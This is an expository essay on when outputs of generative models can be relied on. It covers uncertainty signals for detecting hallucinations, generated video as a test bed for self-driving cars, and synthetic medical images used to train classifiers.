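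Another approach is to generate the same thing several times and see whether the results disagree. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a video game or robot simulation from the player's or robot's actions. They repeated the prediction from different random noise and measured how much the results varied. This and two other signals, including how much the network's guess moves between steps, tracked the actual error on 9,000 test sequences. Fast movement also raised all three signals, so they had to correct for motion. The errors were concentrated in situations with little training data.

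If a model makes the same mistake every time, comparing its repeated answers will not reveal the mistake. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) sorts the wrong answers of language models into "Flickering" ones and "Ghost" ones, which are harder to detect. Signals from a single generation detected Ghost answers with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.79. The AUC is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher alarm score than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of right answers would catch only 10 to 31 per cent of Ghost answers.

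All of these signals measure uncertainty, but a model can break a fine rule without showing any uncertainty. If a diffusion model has learned to generate shadows of any length, its estimate can settle on a wrong length as smoothly as on the right one. The intrinsic dimension would be too high by one for both accurate and inaccurate pictures, so it wouldn't distinguish them. A sequence model that ignores a parity rule gives every pattern the same probability, so the probability can't be used to separate valid patterns from invalid ones. The high detection rates for shapes and clusters therefore don't carry over to rules that the model never learned. Testing whether a signal works for a particular rule also requires examples with known violations, and identifying those violations requires an outside check.

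### Sorting the uses

Whether an output is safe to rely on depends more on what people know about the rule and how serious an error would be than on how good the output looks.

| Situation | What can justify relying on the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the complete rule on every output | Checking every output | A formal proof, a parity rule |
| The rule is known, but checking each output is impossible or too expensive | Measured errors on a sample of the same kind of input | Stopping distances in generated traffic |
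| Nobody has the complete rule | Results of the final use, tested on real cases | A synthetic scan |
| A violation does little harm | A look at the output | An illustration for a story |

In the first situation, even an unreliable generator can be safe if it produces a valid output often enough. In the second and third, the amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm an error would do. A firm that loses $10,000 for every bad design should pay a dollar per design for a reliable check if more than one design in 10,000 is bad.

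### A generated street as a driving test

Developers of self-driving cars want generated video of situations that are too rare or dangerous to record. *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) calls the ability to generate such scenes essential for testing robustness. In a test, the driving system is given video of a generated street and chooses an action, the generator shows what happens next, and the system passes if the car hits nothing.

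Whether a driving system passes a test in generated video can depend on a fine rule. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour stops in 13.8 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. On a wetter road, where it can only brake at 6, it needs 16.1 metres. If a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead on the wetter road and the generator shows the car braking as if the road were dry, the car stops in time in the video but would hit the pedestrian in reality. The video looks natural and follows the coarse rule that braking slows a car, yet the system passes a test it should have failed.

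Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that video generators are particularly weak at predicting the results of rare actions. A generator trained on recordings of human drivers learns what follows the actions those drivers took. If a system under test swerves where a human would have braked, nothing in the recordings supports the generator's prediction. Generated video is attractive because it can show rare scenes, but the generator has the least data for those scenes.

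They propose five levels of evidence, each of which presupposes the one before:

- **L0.** The video looks realistic. This supports no verdict.
- **L1.** The video responds to the driving system's actions, and different actions have different results.
- **L2.** The responses match reality within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the generator refuses inputs outside them.
- **L3.** Testers can tell whether a failure came from the generator or from the driving system.
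- **L4.** Within the stated conditions, measurements show that success in the generated world predicts success on the road.

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two open generators, Vista and Epona, with 400 clips and eight manoeuvres. A separate network estimated the car's path in each generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Visual difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
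| Carried out the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Time for which the average error stayed within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista looked slightly better but followed commands much worse. Two generators are too few to show how visual quality and correct responses are related in general, and the gap in visual quality is small on this measure, though larger on a second one. The estimating network's average error on real clips was 0.77 metres, which is too small to explain the difference in following commands. The absolute values matter more for testing. Braking from 50 kilometres per hour at 7 metres per second squared takes two seconds, so Vista's path leaves the half-lane margin before an emergency stop ends. Both generators were also poor at starting and stopping,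 which a braking test depends on.

Conventional driving simulators also make errors, but engineers can test the tyre model or the brakes separately and know which equations the simulator uses in a new situation. A generative model has no such parts, so its accuracy in familiar traffic is weaker evidence about an unfamiliar swerve. This difference matters more than the one Oefinger and colleagues emphasise, which is that a conventional simulator's errors can be measured against recordings, while a generative model's cannot because it invents futures that nobody recorded. They overstate that contrast, since a conventional simulator also has no recording of a crash that never happened, and they themselves measured how far generated paths strayed from commands.

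Regulators now ask for this kind of evidence. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, and must also test on tracks and real roads. In November, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* described a companion standard, ISO/PAS 34506, for judging virtual test environments. It covers how the simulation performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. A representative of Wayve, a company that contributed to the standard, hoped it would develop further to cover the latest simulation methods. Before the standard was published, Oefinger and colleagues wrote that no existing procedure had been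 adapted to generative models. They also acknowledge that their own levels are a proposal, and that L2 requires reliably detecting inputs outside the training conditions, which no general method can do yet.

### Synthetic scans as training material

A hospital might use synthetic scans to train a classifier that recognises a disease. No list of rules defines an anatomically correct scan, but developers can test the finished classifier on scans of real patients. An error in a synthetic scan then matters only if it makes the classifier worse.

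Some studies found little harm in training medical classifiers on synthetic images. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) trained classifiers to find blood clots in the lungs. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images had slightly lower AUCs than those trained on real ones when tested on real scans from one large collection. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* replaced real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10 per cent, and the accuracy of its leukaemia classifiers on real patients stayed stable.

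Imprecise images can be good enough to train a classifier because it learns from what distinguishes the classes. If a generator draws the ribs slightly wrong in every chest X-ray, the error doesn't help to separate sick patients from healthy ones, and the classifier can ignore it. If the generator draws them wrong only in X-rays with pneumonia, the classifier may learn to recognise pneumonia by the error and then miss the disease in real patients.

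*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) found that training on synthetic images alone worked for pneumonia, kidney stones and detached retinas, but the reliability of the predicted probabilities varied between tasks. Artefacts reduced performance, particularly for chest X-rays and ultrasound of the neck arteries, and the images needed curation before they were useful. Clinicians could tell real from synthetic images with 76 per cent accuracy, yet the synthetic ones still contained features that helped in training. Realistic images can also be wrong, so appearance alone does not show whether an image is useful. The review *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* concludes that purely synthetic training sets generally have limited value, while adding synthetic images to real ones brings modest gains.

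Errors can also build up when developers train new generators on old generators' output. When Aithal and colleagues did this with their shape pictures, the share that broke the rule grew rapidly from 5 per cent. Filtering by trajectory variance slowed the growth.

The standard is stricter when a doctor reads the generated image itself, because a wrong structure affects that patient's diagnosis even if the results are good on average. Sobieski and colleagues used a diffusion model to reconstruct brain scans from incomplete, noisy X-ray data, as in a low-dose scan. A classifier for five types of bleeding had an average precision of 0.38 on the original scans and 0.27 on the reconstructions. Part of the drop comes from a general loss of quality rather than invented anatomy.

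### When approximate correctness is enough

Many uses don't need an exact rule. A film storyboard works with shadows of any plausible length. A chemist can use a predicted structure to choose the next experiment because the laboratory work will show whether the prediction was right. Even a driving simulator with the wrong braking distance can be useful for comparing two systems, as long as the error doesn't favour one of them. Oefinger and colleagues cite work on robots in which rankings from a generated world correlated with real results. However, a correct ranking doesn't establish that the better system is safe.

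The alternatives to a generator usually aren't expected to be perfect either. The UN rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, who also makes mistakes. Radiologists disagreed with one another about which X-rays were synthetic, especially when the generator had started from a real one. If a generator makes fewer serious errors than the people or simulators it would replace, on the same cases, its remaining rule violations are no reason to reject it.

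Such a comparison has to account for how often errors coincide. If two radiologists each miss 10 per cent of fractures, and their misses are independent, they both miss only 1 per cent. In practice, both will find the same fractures difficult, so the figure will be higher. If a generator always makes the same mistake on the same input, every user who gives it that input will get the same mistake.
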